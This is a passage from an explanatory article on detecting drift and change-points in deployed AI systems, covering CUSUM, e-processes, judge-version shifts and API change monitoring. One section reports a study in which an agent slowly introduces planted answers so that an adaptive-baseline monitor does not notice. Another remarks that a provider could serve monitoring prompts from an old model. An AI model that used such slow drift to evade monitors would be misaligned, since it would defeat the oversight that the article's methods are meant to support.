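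In simulations in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), three methods that fitted steps, a trend and a season together rarely found change-points in records that had none. If the slope may also change, the analyst can use methods that fit sloping lines between change-points. *Detecting linear trend changes in data sequences* (2019) compared several such methods and found that its own, TrendSegment, estimated the number of changes about as well as narrowest-over-threshold but located them slightly less accurately.

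Fitting a weekly pattern only slightly reduces the power to detect a lasting step, because 180 days contain 25 full weeks and such a step hardly resembles a weekly cycle. Fitting a trend reduces it much more, because a straight line accounts for three quarters of the squared signal of a step in the middle of a record. In the running example, allowing for an unknown trend would lower the expected statistic from 3.8σ to 1.9σ and the chance of detecting the drop from 73% to about 10%. Estimating the trend from an earlier period avoids most of this loss, but only if the trend has stayed the same. A yearly cycle is even harder to allow for, because half a year of data is too short to distinguish it from a trend.

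The operator can instead decide that small movements do not matter. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, test whether a metric ever moves more than a stated distance Δ from its average in an earlier period. Their test compares that average with the average of every later window above a minimum length. For a window of c days, the main part of the score is

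√c × ( | earlier average − window average | − Δ )

The test scores both short windows, which can catch brief departures, and long windows, which can catch small departures. It subtracts a larger allowance from the scores of short windows, because there are more of them, and then takes the highest score. The metric may drift or jump in any pattern, and the threshold accounts for autocorrelation.

Choosing Δ means deciding how much deterioration is acceptable in practice. If there is no obvious choice, the operator can report the largest Δ that the data rule out, meaning that the metric has moved by at least that much. Allowing for Δ makes the test less sensitive. With Δ set at 2 points, a 4-point drop exceeds the limit by only 2 points, so detecting it takes roughly four times as much data as it would with Δ at zero.

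*Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) extends the idea to live data, and *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series* (2017) applies it to many series at once and estimates which ones changed by more than the limit. Users of either method still need to understand the traffic, because a new group of users can easily move a metric by more than Δ.

### Baselines that adapt

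Many monitoring systems compare today's value with a recent average so that slow movement does not trigger alarms, but this means they can also miss slow harm. If the running pass rate falls steadily by 4 points every 90 days and the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, the expected gap between today's rate and the baseline is only 0.7 points. That is well below the allowance of 2 points that Page's CUSUM subtracted each day in the earlier example. The gap would still be 0.7 points after a year, although the pass rate would have fallen by 16 points.

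*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates this problem with five AI agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, so a group working normally had to keep learning. A monitor summarised the similarity of the agents' answers over time in a single number and raised an alarm when that number left a band around its baseline. With the baseline fixed on steps 100 to 300, the agents' normal learning set off repeated alarms. The number stayed mostly inside the band when the baseline was taken from the latest 200 steps instead.

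The researchers then made one agent give a planted answer from step 400 onward, with a probability that rose to 75%. When the rise took ten steps, the adaptive chart clearly detected it. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved along with the agents and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy declined and settled at a lower level. In 100 repetitions with a simple program in place of the language model and a band of five standard deviations on either side, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

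If the baseline covers the latest w observations and a metric shifts once, the baseline contains only shifted values after w observations, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues point out that Page's CUSUM has the same weakness if it uses such a baseline. CUSUM can add up small deviations while the shift is entering the window, but an attacker can prevent this by keeping each deviation below the allowance. Their proof assumes independent observations, and they concede that their own simulation violates this assumption. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack.

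For an ordinary operator, the obvious compromise is to keep two baselines. The operator uses an adaptive baseline to detect sudden changes, compares the metric with a fixed baseline every month or so, and asks a person to explain any difference larger than a stated limit Δ.

### When the judge changes

If an AI judge supplies the scores, an update to the judge can move many metrics on the same day. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations of an individual score. A shift of that size would move a daily average over 50 outputs by about two of the average's own standard deviations, nearly four times the shift in the running example.

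An average does not describe the changes in the other two judges well. The new Gemma judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. A metric based on such scores would become almost flat and could hide later changes in the product. Similarly, in MOSS, a monitoring system described below, GPT-5 was barely better than chance at telling bad product recommendations from good ones when it used a scoring prompt tuned for OpenAI's o3.

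Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before an operator switches judges. If the scores have only moved up or down, the operator can recalibrate them. If the order of the items has changed, the operator should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the new judge is unusable. This works when the operator knows about the update, but a provider may change a judge without notice.

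*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) handles unannounced updates with anchor items, a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored.

1. Before monitoring starts, the operator measures the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors.
2. During monitoring, the current judge regularly rescores an anchor chosen at random. In the main experiments there were 200 anchors, and the judge rescored one for every five live items.
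3. One alarm watches for a fall in the live scores. Another watches for a change in the gap on the anchors, in either direction.
4. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the live alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the live alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not follow in time, the verdict is that the system changed.

The verdicts rely on the fact that a worse product cannot affect the anchors, whose outputs and human scores do not change. Each alarm uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the operator may check after every item.

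Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Li ran 60 simulated streams for each condition, each with 1,200 items and any change coming after item 300. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. One change replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, and another kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to score more strictly. The table compares three ways of watching the same anchor scores, with the HelpSteer2 result first and the TL;DR result second.

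| Method | False alarms with no change | Detected new version | Detected strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's e-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, compares recent scores with the baseline at a 5% error rate after every observation. It raises many false alarms because it doesn't correct for this repeated testing, and it would probably do so on any series. Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to Page's CUSUM, is a fairer comparison because Li set its threshold on 60 separate streams without a change. It raised few false alarms but mostly missed the subtle version update. Even the e-process took a median of about 500 items to detect that update.

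Deciding whether the system or the judge had changed was harder than detecting a change. The strict prompt also lowered the live scores, so the live alarm sometimes went off long before the anchor alarm. When the rule waited 50 items for the anchor alarm, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and 5 of 120 TL;DR streams. Waiting 300 items reduced these errors to 10 and 0. With only 50 anchors, rescored once every 20 items, the rule attributed a larger, artificial change in the judge to the system in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. An operator who monitors the live scores more closely therefore needs to rescore anchors more often.

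The method costs about two thirds as much as having the strong judge score every live item, plus the cost of the human labels. It is less good at finding real faults in the product. It correctly reported a simulated decline in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams, and in most of the others it reported no change. If the product and the judge change together, the method reports "judge" by design, so the operator must check the product again after recalibrating. Li also notes that the method is weaker when a judge changes on only one topic, and that the human scores can go out of date.

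The anchors must also resemble the live outputs. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, the new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on other proposals. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shifted scores by 0.45 on the anchors but by 0.73 on the rest. Anchors can therefore show that a judge has changed without showing how much to correct the live scores.

### A drift check in production

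In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler check at the American retailer Target. Every four hours, an AI judge scores a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10. The system warns of a sudden change if the average score is at least 1.5 points below its seven-day average, or if the share of poor recommendations is at least 15 percentage points above its seven-day average. A 2-point rise in the score also triggers an alert, because the team considers a data fault more likely than such a sudden improvement. For gradual changes, the system compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average and warns if the score has fallen by 1 point or the share of poor recommendations has risen by 10 percentage points.

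The 30-day baseline also moves with the score, so it can hide a slow decline. If the score fell steadily by 2 points a month, the gap between the two averages would settle at about 0.8 points, just below the limit for a warning, though the share of poor recommendations might still trigger one. Nesen and colleagues intend the check to complement regular rescoring of a fixed set of items, which could reveal a change in the judge. They chose the limits by judgement and have not yet measured delays or false alarms, so although MOSS shows that such a check is easy to run, it does not show how well the check works.

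### From moved metrics to a cause

An operator who tracks several kinds of series can narrow down the cause by looking at which ones moved. The table assumes that the same judge scores them all.

| What changed | Fixed prompts | Live traffic | Reference model on live traffic | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed system | moves | moves | steady | steady |
| Users or their tasks | steady | moves | moves | steady |
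| The judge | moves | moves | moves | moves |
| The test set | moves | steady | steady | steady |

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) automates part of this diagnosis for ordinary prediction models. It uses two classifiers to distinguish old data from recent data, one given only the inputs and the other given the outcomes as well. If adding the outcomes improves the classification, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, and retraining makes sense. If only the inputs have changed, the existing model may still be right. Page–Hinkley and similar detectors use only the model's errors, so they cannot distinguish these two cases, and in Oda's tests they raised alarms when only the inputs had changed.

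Oda's monitor made no mistakes in 40 simulated streams, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 9%. It took 500 to 1,650 observations to raise an alarm. It also needs correct outcomes for recent data, which are expensive to obtain for open-ended answers. When old and recent inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that they are not comparable, because there is too little data to tell whether the model would still handle the old inputs as before.

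None of these methods can distinguish between causes in the same row of the table, such as a new system prompt and a faulty server. The operator needs a release log to see which happened near the estimated date, and even an event with a matching date may not have caused the shift. Lund and Shi report that American weather stations move or replace an instrument about six times a century, and that only about half of these events shift the average temperature.

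A controlled rollback sends a random half of the requests to the previous version. This gives much stronger evidence because both halves share the same users, season and judge. If the old version does better by about as much as the metric fell, the release very likely caused the fall. Nesen and colleagues made a similar comparison by running an old and a new recommendation method on the same 99 products. The judge flagged 41.6% of the old method's recommendations as poor and 9.8% of the new one's.

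If two changes went out together, the operator must test them separately, and also in combination if they might affect each other. A customer who uses a model through an API may not have the provider's release log or access to the old version. They can still show that something changed on the provider's side by keeping their prompts, settings and scoring fixed, but only the provider can find out what it was.

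## Can the method run every day without too many false alarms?

Wild binary segmentation is designed for a finished record, but a deployed model's record grows every day. Rerunning the method each morning on the latest 180 days works poorly, even with a threshold set by simulation.

### Rerunning the search each morning

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single search. If the operator repeats the search every morning and nothing changes, the search will report a false change on about 18 mornings a year. These mornings come in runs, because successive windows share 179 of their 180 days. If the operator sets a separate 5% threshold for each of 40 metrics, about two metrics will show a false change on an average morning. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, warn that rerunning a retrospective method after every observation is unlikely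 to succeed, partly because the repeated tests depend heavily on one another.

The method can detect a real change and later stop reporting it while the change persists. In the running example, the drop in the pass rate must last about 42 days before its expected CUSUM statistic reaches the single-scan threshold of 3.2σ. Around that time, each new day adds only about 0.03σ to the expected statistic, while chance moves the statistic by about 0.14σ from day to day, so it may cross the threshold several times in both directions. The expected statistic falls below the threshold again 138 days after the drop, when only 42 days from before the drop remain in the window. The change-point then tends to disappear from the results, although the pass rate is still 54%.

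The search is also least sensitive in the first few days after a change, when detection matters most for a live monitor. Of the 971,970 comparisons in a full search of 180 days, fewer than 2% use an interval that ends today. The rest repeat comparisons from earlier mornings, but the threshold must still allow for them.

Operators therefore usually check each day's values with a live detector such as Page's CUSUM. When it raises an alarm, they run wild binary segmentation once to date the change or changes, and use an attribution method to identify which metrics moved.

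The search after the alarm uses the same data as the live detector, so it does not independently confirm the change. A chance run of bad results that sets off the detector will often show up as a change in the search too. The search can also miss a real change, so a result below its threshold is not a reason to dismiss the alarm. If the alarm comes 25 days after the drop in the running example, each changed metric has an expected statistic of only about 2.5σ in the 115-day record, though it will be somewhat higher in practice because alarms tend to follow unusually bad stretches. The best split can still serve as a rough date for the change.

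Chen and colleagues give a confidence interval for the date of the change in their later work on inference after an alarm. The interval starts a safety margin before about where the running sums began to climb, and ends at the alarm. It has its stated coverage even if the operator collects no more data, and it is typically about as long as the detection delay. They also show that naively applying retrospective methods after an alarm can give poor results.

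### Run length and delay

Most live detectors eventually raise a false alarm, so a single percentage does not describe their error rate well. Halme and Koivunen (2026) describe the two usual measures in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. The average run length is the average time to an alarm when nothing changes. The detection delay is the average time from a real change to its alarm, often calculated for the change date that gives the longest delay.

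For Page's CUSUM, the two are linked through the alarm limit. Suppose the running sum adds up logarithms of probability ratios and the limit is b. The average run length is then at least e^b, so setting b to the logarithm of the desired run length is safe. After a shift of δ standard deviations, the sum gains δ²/2 a day on average. This gives the approximation

delay ≈ log(average run length) / (δ²/2)

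The pass rate in the running example falls by 0.57 standard deviations, so the sum gains about 0.16 a day. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising the limit by 2.3, which delays detection by about 14 more days.

The formula describes this trade well but overstates the delay itself, because the bound e^b is cautious. A limit of log 200 would actually give a false alarm about every 2,300 days. The more exact approximation used earlier gives these figures for a chart that watches only for a fall in the pass rate:

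| Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 200 days | 16 days |
| 370 days | 20 days |
| 2,000 days | 29 days |
| 14,800 days | 41 days |

A chart with an average run length of 370 days before a false alarm still has about an 8% chance of raising one in its first 30 days, because waiting times for false alarms roughly follow an exponential distribution.

A simple alarm at three standard deviations also has an average run length of about 370 days. With 40 independent charts, the operator would get a false alarm about every nine days (370/40). To bring the whole dashboard back to one false alarm in 370 days, each chart needs an average run length of 14,800 days. With Page's CUSUM on every metric, this would raise the average delay for each changed metric from 20 days to 41. But the operator only has to wait for the first alarm, which would come after roughly 25 days if three metrics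 had changed.

### A live detector for many metrics

Separate charts don't combine the evidence when several metrics move a little on the same day. Chen and colleagues' live detector, ocd, combines the metrics as follows.

1. For every metric, it runs several versions of Page's CUSUM, each tuned to a different size and direction of change. With 40 metrics, this takes 560 running sums.
2. Each running sum records how many days have passed since its last reset. This is its estimate of how long ago the change happened.
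3. The detector takes one running sum at a time and adds up every other metric over the same number of days. It scales each total by its noise and squares it.
4. It combines these squares in two ways, by adding all of them and by adding only the large ones.
5. It raises an alarm if either sum of squares, or the largest running sum for a single metric, exceeds its limit.

Together, the three scores cover changes in one metric, a few metrics or many, much like the combined scores for a finished record. The detector stores totals instead of the full history, so its memory and computing needs do not grow with time.

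The operator must state the smallest total change worth detecting, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the running example, the total change is 0.57 × √3, or about 1. Chen and colleagues set the limits by simulation and compared their detector with two methods that use only the latest 200 observations, one by Xie and Siegmund and the other by Chan. In the simulations below, five of 100 series changed and the average run length was about 5,000 observations. The other columns give average delays.

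| Total change | Chen and colleagues | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 42.0 |
| 0.5 | 174.8 | 194.3 | 163.7 |
| 0.25 | 583.5 | 2,147 | 1,888.8 |

The moving windows do as well or slightly better unless the change is very small. Once the change is 200 observations old, the window contains only data from after it, so the evidence stops growing. If that evidence is too weak to trigger the alarm, waiting longer helps only because random variation may eventually trigger it.

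The second row is close to the running example. An operator would wait about a month and a half for an alarm and would get a false one about every 14 years. Most operators would probably accept more false alarms for a shorter delay.

In simulations by Gong and colleagues, this detector took 37.2 observations on average to detect a change in one of 100 streams, more than twice as long as methods based on higher criticism or the smallest p-value. When all 100 streams changed, it took 1.0 and was faster than both. An operator who mainly expects a single metric to fail may do better with a separate chart for each metric.

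Chen and colleagues also tried the detector on ground-motion data from 39 sensor channels in California. They used the first four minutes as a baseline and removed some of the correlation between readings at different times. With an average run length of one day, the alarm came 9.8 seconds after a small earthquake about 50 kilometres away. The fastest seismic waves need at least eight seconds to cover that distance, so the detector added little delay. But this was a single event, and the four-minute baseline contained thousands of readings from each channel, which an operator with daily metrics would need years to collect.

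### Betting against "no change"

The average run length limits how often false alarms occur, whereas an e-process can limit the chance of ever having one. An e-process is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose the operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the pass rate is still 58%. Before each task, the operator stakes all the money on a bet designed for a fall to 54%. If the model fails the task, the bet multiplies the money by 0.46/0.42, or 1.095. If the model passes, it multiplies the money by 0.54/0.58, or 0.931. As long as the true pass rate is 58%, the average multiplier is

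0.42 × 1.095 + 0.58 × 0.931 = 1

The game is therefore fair, so the operator cannot expect to make money while nothing has changed. If the operator's money grows a lot, either they have been very lucky or the pass rate has fallen.

A fair game also limits how often such luck can happen. An operator who stops as soon as the money reaches 20 units has at most a 5% chance of getting there. If the chance were higher, the average final amount would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, but a fair game keeps the average at the starting 1 unit. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check. In general, raising the alarm at 1/α units keeps this chance at or below α, a result called Ville's inequality.

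The money takes longer to reach 20 units if the operator starts betting well before the pass rate falls. If the operator started on the day of the fall, it would typically take about 18 days. If the operator had started 90 days earlier, the money would have shrunk to about half a millionth of a unit by the day of the fall, and would then take about 108 days to reach 20 units.

Page's CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its sum at zero. The logarithm of the money is Page's running sum without the resets. An e-process cannot restore lost money, because the game would no longer be fair. Instead, the operator can divide the first unit into many smaller stakes and start betting with a new one each day. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives day t a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)), and these stakes add up to one over an unlimited period. For a change after day 90, the relevant stake is day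 91's, which is 1/8,372. It must grow to 20 units, which takes about 74 days in the running example. For a change after three years, it takes about 104 days.

An e-detector allows occasional false alarms in return for a shorter delay. The operator starts a new bet of one unit every day and raises an alarm when the total reaches, say, 370 units. If nothing has changed, the average total when the operator stops is at most the average number of days so far, so reaching 370 units takes at least 370 days on average. Adding up all the bets gives the Shiryaev–Roberts method, and keeping only the largest gives a version of Page's CUSUM. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, Page's CUSUM had the shortest delay for a change at the very start of monitoring, which was the hardest case for every method. Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for later changes.

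These methods extend easily to 40 metrics. Dandapanthula and Ramdas run one e-detector per metric. Their simplest rule multiplies each metric's threshold by 40, which would add about 23 days to the delay in the running example. Their other rule lowers the threshold when several metrics show strong evidence of a change at the same time. With three such metrics, each has to reach only a third of the simplest rule's threshold, which saves about seven days. Neither rule requires an estimate of the correlations between metrics, but every bet must remain fair given the history of all the metrics.

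### What recent tests found

Farran's method monitors a model that assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. The method records where each actual outcome falls in the predicted range and ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method bets against this by favouring ranks that have recently been common. It requires no separate baseline period.

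Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. False alarms occurred in 3.8% of streams, below the permitted 5%. The method detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the data and spread.

ADWIN, an established detector that adjusts its own window length, did better on every measure, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and average delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. Its advantage might not last in longer streams, because its guarantee covers each window but not unlimited monitoring. However, an operator who replaces the detector every few thousand observations may not need a guarantee that covers unlimited monitoring.

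Page–Hinkley raised a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams, but Farran used the software's default settings. The same detector raised few false alarms with the limit that Li tuned for the judge-drift test. Farran's result is therefore a good reason to distrust default limits, but it is weak evidence about the detector itself.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) also found that a default limit can fail badly. Singh drew daily batches from a census dataset with 14 features and counted false alarms over 30 days without drift. Singh used the usual industry limit of 0.2 for the population stability index, which compares the share of records in each of several bins with a reference. The numbers below are averages over five runs.

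| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

The limit is the same for every batch size, even though small batches vary more. With ten bins and 50 records, each bin contains only about five records, so each bin's share of the records changes a lot by chance. An operator who samples 50 answers a day, as in the running example, would get an alarm every day.

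The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, raised false alarms on 0.4 days or fewer at every batch size. This seems too low, because if a significant result for any one of 14 independent features counted as an alarm, a 5% test would raise one on about half the days. Singh reports that correcting for the number of features greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without the correction, so the software may have applied it in both cases. The study therefore supports its warning about small batches better than its recommendation of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

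A detector can also have a low false-alarm rate because it is insensitive. One method in Singh's comparison, maximum mean discrepancy, raised very few false alarms but missed every real shift, even when people's recorded ages rose by 20 years.

### Monitoring with few labels

Checking answers by hand is expensive, so an operator may have only a few reliable labels a day. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label many more answers and corrects its bias with the reliable labels. Suppose the labelling model marks 20% of the unchecked answers as wrong. It marks 25% of the hand-checked answers as wrong, but 30% of them actually are. Adding the missing 5 percentage points to the 20% gives a corrected estimate of 25% for the unchecked answers.

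The monitor computes the average error rate since deployment and a lower confidence bound on it that remains valid at every step. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the error rate before deployment, plus a margin for uncertainty in that rate, by more than a chosen tolerance.

In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. The monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The true average error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 when the monitor used only the labelled answers. The choice of labelling model mattered more, as the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest one and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

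The extra labels therefore helped only modestly. The delay was still long, even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most operators would want. Using the average since deployment also makes late changes harder to detect. In the experiment, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit after 200 good steps. After 2,000 good steps, it would take about 800. An operator could restart the average every few months, but each restart would bring a new chance of a false alarm.

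Zhang and colleagues do not assume that the data stay the same before a harmful change. The guarantee holds however users and tasks drift, as long as the average error rate stays within the tolerance. The labels must be correct, and the labelled answers must be a random sample of current traffic.

### Letting the monitor choose what to measure

All these detectors need a metric chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can change its metric as it runs. One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The monitor bets that the answer for the next text will differ from the average in a set of older texts. The bet is fair because the monitor chooses the question before it receives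 the next text.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and notes drafted by an AI scribe in a rheumatology department. In the reviews, the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, and the version with questions detected the change faster than the other practical methods. It was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change. For the scribe, the researchers built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Numerical summaries of the whole text worked better than individual questions here, because the update had changed the notes in many ways. The questions still helped explain the change, showing, for example, that doctors less often had to restructure a draft or remove unnecessary material.

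The guarantee on the average run length becomes exact only as the number of older texts grows very large. In the experiments, 30 texts were enough to control false alarms. But a share estimated from 30 texts can easily be off by 9 percentage points, so an operator who wants years between false alarms should probably use more.

### What the guarantees still assume

Most of these guarantees assume that observations are independent and follow the same distribution until the change. If bad days tend to follow bad days, a bet that looks fair on average is no longer fair after a bad day. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive days, the average run length of the pass-rate chart would fall from 200 days to roughly a month. The operator has to base each bet on what the previous days predict, or replay a long record from a stable period and set a limit that keeps false alarms rare enough. Checking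 an e-process less often would not solve the problem, because the bets would still be unfair.

Farran's ranks still depend on this assumption, even though they need no baseline period. A trend or a weekly cycle makes some ranks more likely than others even when the model has not changed. After a change, the new values also gradually join the comparison group, which weakens the signal. If the stable period was long, the method may respond too slowly to raise an alarm before the signal fades.

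Running more tasks each day can shorten the delay without adding false alarms. With 500 tasks a day instead of 50, a pass-rate chart that averages 14,800 days between false alarms would detect the 4-point drop in five to six days instead of 41. That is still longer than the four days the harmful prompt line stayed in Claude Code.

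## How well has this worked on real AI systems?

Researchers have detected changes in commercial AI models and have tested CUSUM on AI model outputs, but mostly in separate studies. The studies with the most real data looked only for signs that a provider had changed the model it was serving. The CUSUM tests mostly used changes that the researchers had scheduled or simulated.

### Watching a single token

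A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to look for changes very cheaply. They sent the prompt "x", asked for a one-token reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Most changes to a model affect all its weights, so they should alter these log probabilities at least slightly, even if the prompt is unrelated to the change.

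The log probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed. Servers process requests in groups, and the other requests in a group slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different chips. The test therefore averages each token's log probability within each of two sets of samples, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and averages these differences over all tokens. This treats each token as a separate series and combines their shifts, much as the joint scores do for 40 metrics.

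To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
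| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probabilities are far cheaper than the algebra questions, but they may not be more accurate overall, because the two methods' uncertainty intervals overlap. They also did much better on some small changes. They still gave an AUC of at least 0.9 with about one weight in 1,000 deleted, while the algebra questions reached that level only when at least one in 16 was deleted.

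Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The monitoring periods totalled 42.8 years, so the average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. All but three were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because their weights are public. The rule flagged no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but their monitoring periods totalled only 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

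In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed any. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the rule missed.

The strict limits probably kept false alarms rare. The 42.8 years contain about 375,000 hours, so an ordinary 5% test would have raised thousands of false alarms. But the limits also made the field version much less sensitive than the laboratory version. A score of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The finding that the test can detect a single step of fine-tuning therefore does not apply to the 189 endpoints.

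The rule could also miss a large change that happened gradually. Suppose a provider moved its traffic to a new model over ten days, and the score between the old and new models was 3.0. If the averages moved steadily, neighbouring days would differ by only 0.3, well below the limit. Page's CUSUM with a fixed baseline could add up these small differences. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as an alternative to explore but did not test it.

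### Detecting changes from the text alone

Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answer.

B3IT uses the model's temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and rounding errors or conditions on the server decide which one appears. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. B3IT finds these prompts by sending the model many very short prompts, three times each, and keeping those that give more than one answer.

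In laboratory tests on nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days. They first collected 50 answers to each of up to five tied prompts, then three answers to each prompt per day. They measured the distance between the daily answers and the original ones on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

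Sampling alone is unlikely to cause a false alarm under this rule. If a prompt's two tokens are equally likely, three answers agree a quarter of the time. For the average distance to reach 0.5, all five prompts would have to give three matching answers on the same day, which happens on about one day in 1,000. This assumes that the two tokens stay equally likely, but a change in server load or hardware could make one token more likely for days while the weights stayed the same.

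B3IT detected eight persistent changes, one of which matches a public record. On 29 January, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. They may reflect a similar replacement, because Together had announced on 23 January that it was redirecting requests for the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1. The confirmed change was easy to detect, since replacing the whole model is about as large a change as a provider can make.

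The monitoring periods add up to only 3.3 years, so eight changes is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two studies monitored different endpoints and used different rules. B3IT's four-day requirement also excludes short faults, such as those a provider repairs within a day or two.

### A changed model and changed behaviour

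Both methods can detect that something about the served model has changed, but neither shows whether it now refuses more requests, writes worse code or gives longer answers. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The monitor raised an alarm, although users might not have noticed the change.

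Even if an attribution method identified which tokens shifted after the prompt "x", with a controlled error rate, the operator would still know nothing about the model's refusals or the code it writes.

The methods can also miss changes in behaviour. For example, a new limit on answer length may not affect the first token. Both methods send very short prompts through an API, so they would probably have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which did not affect the API. An operator who builds a product on someone else's model could still use one of them to produce an inexpensive extra series to monitor. If that series shifts on the same day as the product's pass rate, the provider's model or servers become the most likely causes.

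Providers can also make such monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests more expensive. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep sending them to the old model, though Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might discover this through inconsistencies elsewhere.

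### CUSUM in long conversations

Some of the earlier tests of CUSUM were on medical AI, such as those of Feng and colleagues' 2022 procedure. In medicine, the outcome eventually shows whether a prediction was right. An AI assistant's answers often can't be checked this way, so researchers who test CUSUM on language models tend to use tasks with exact answers.

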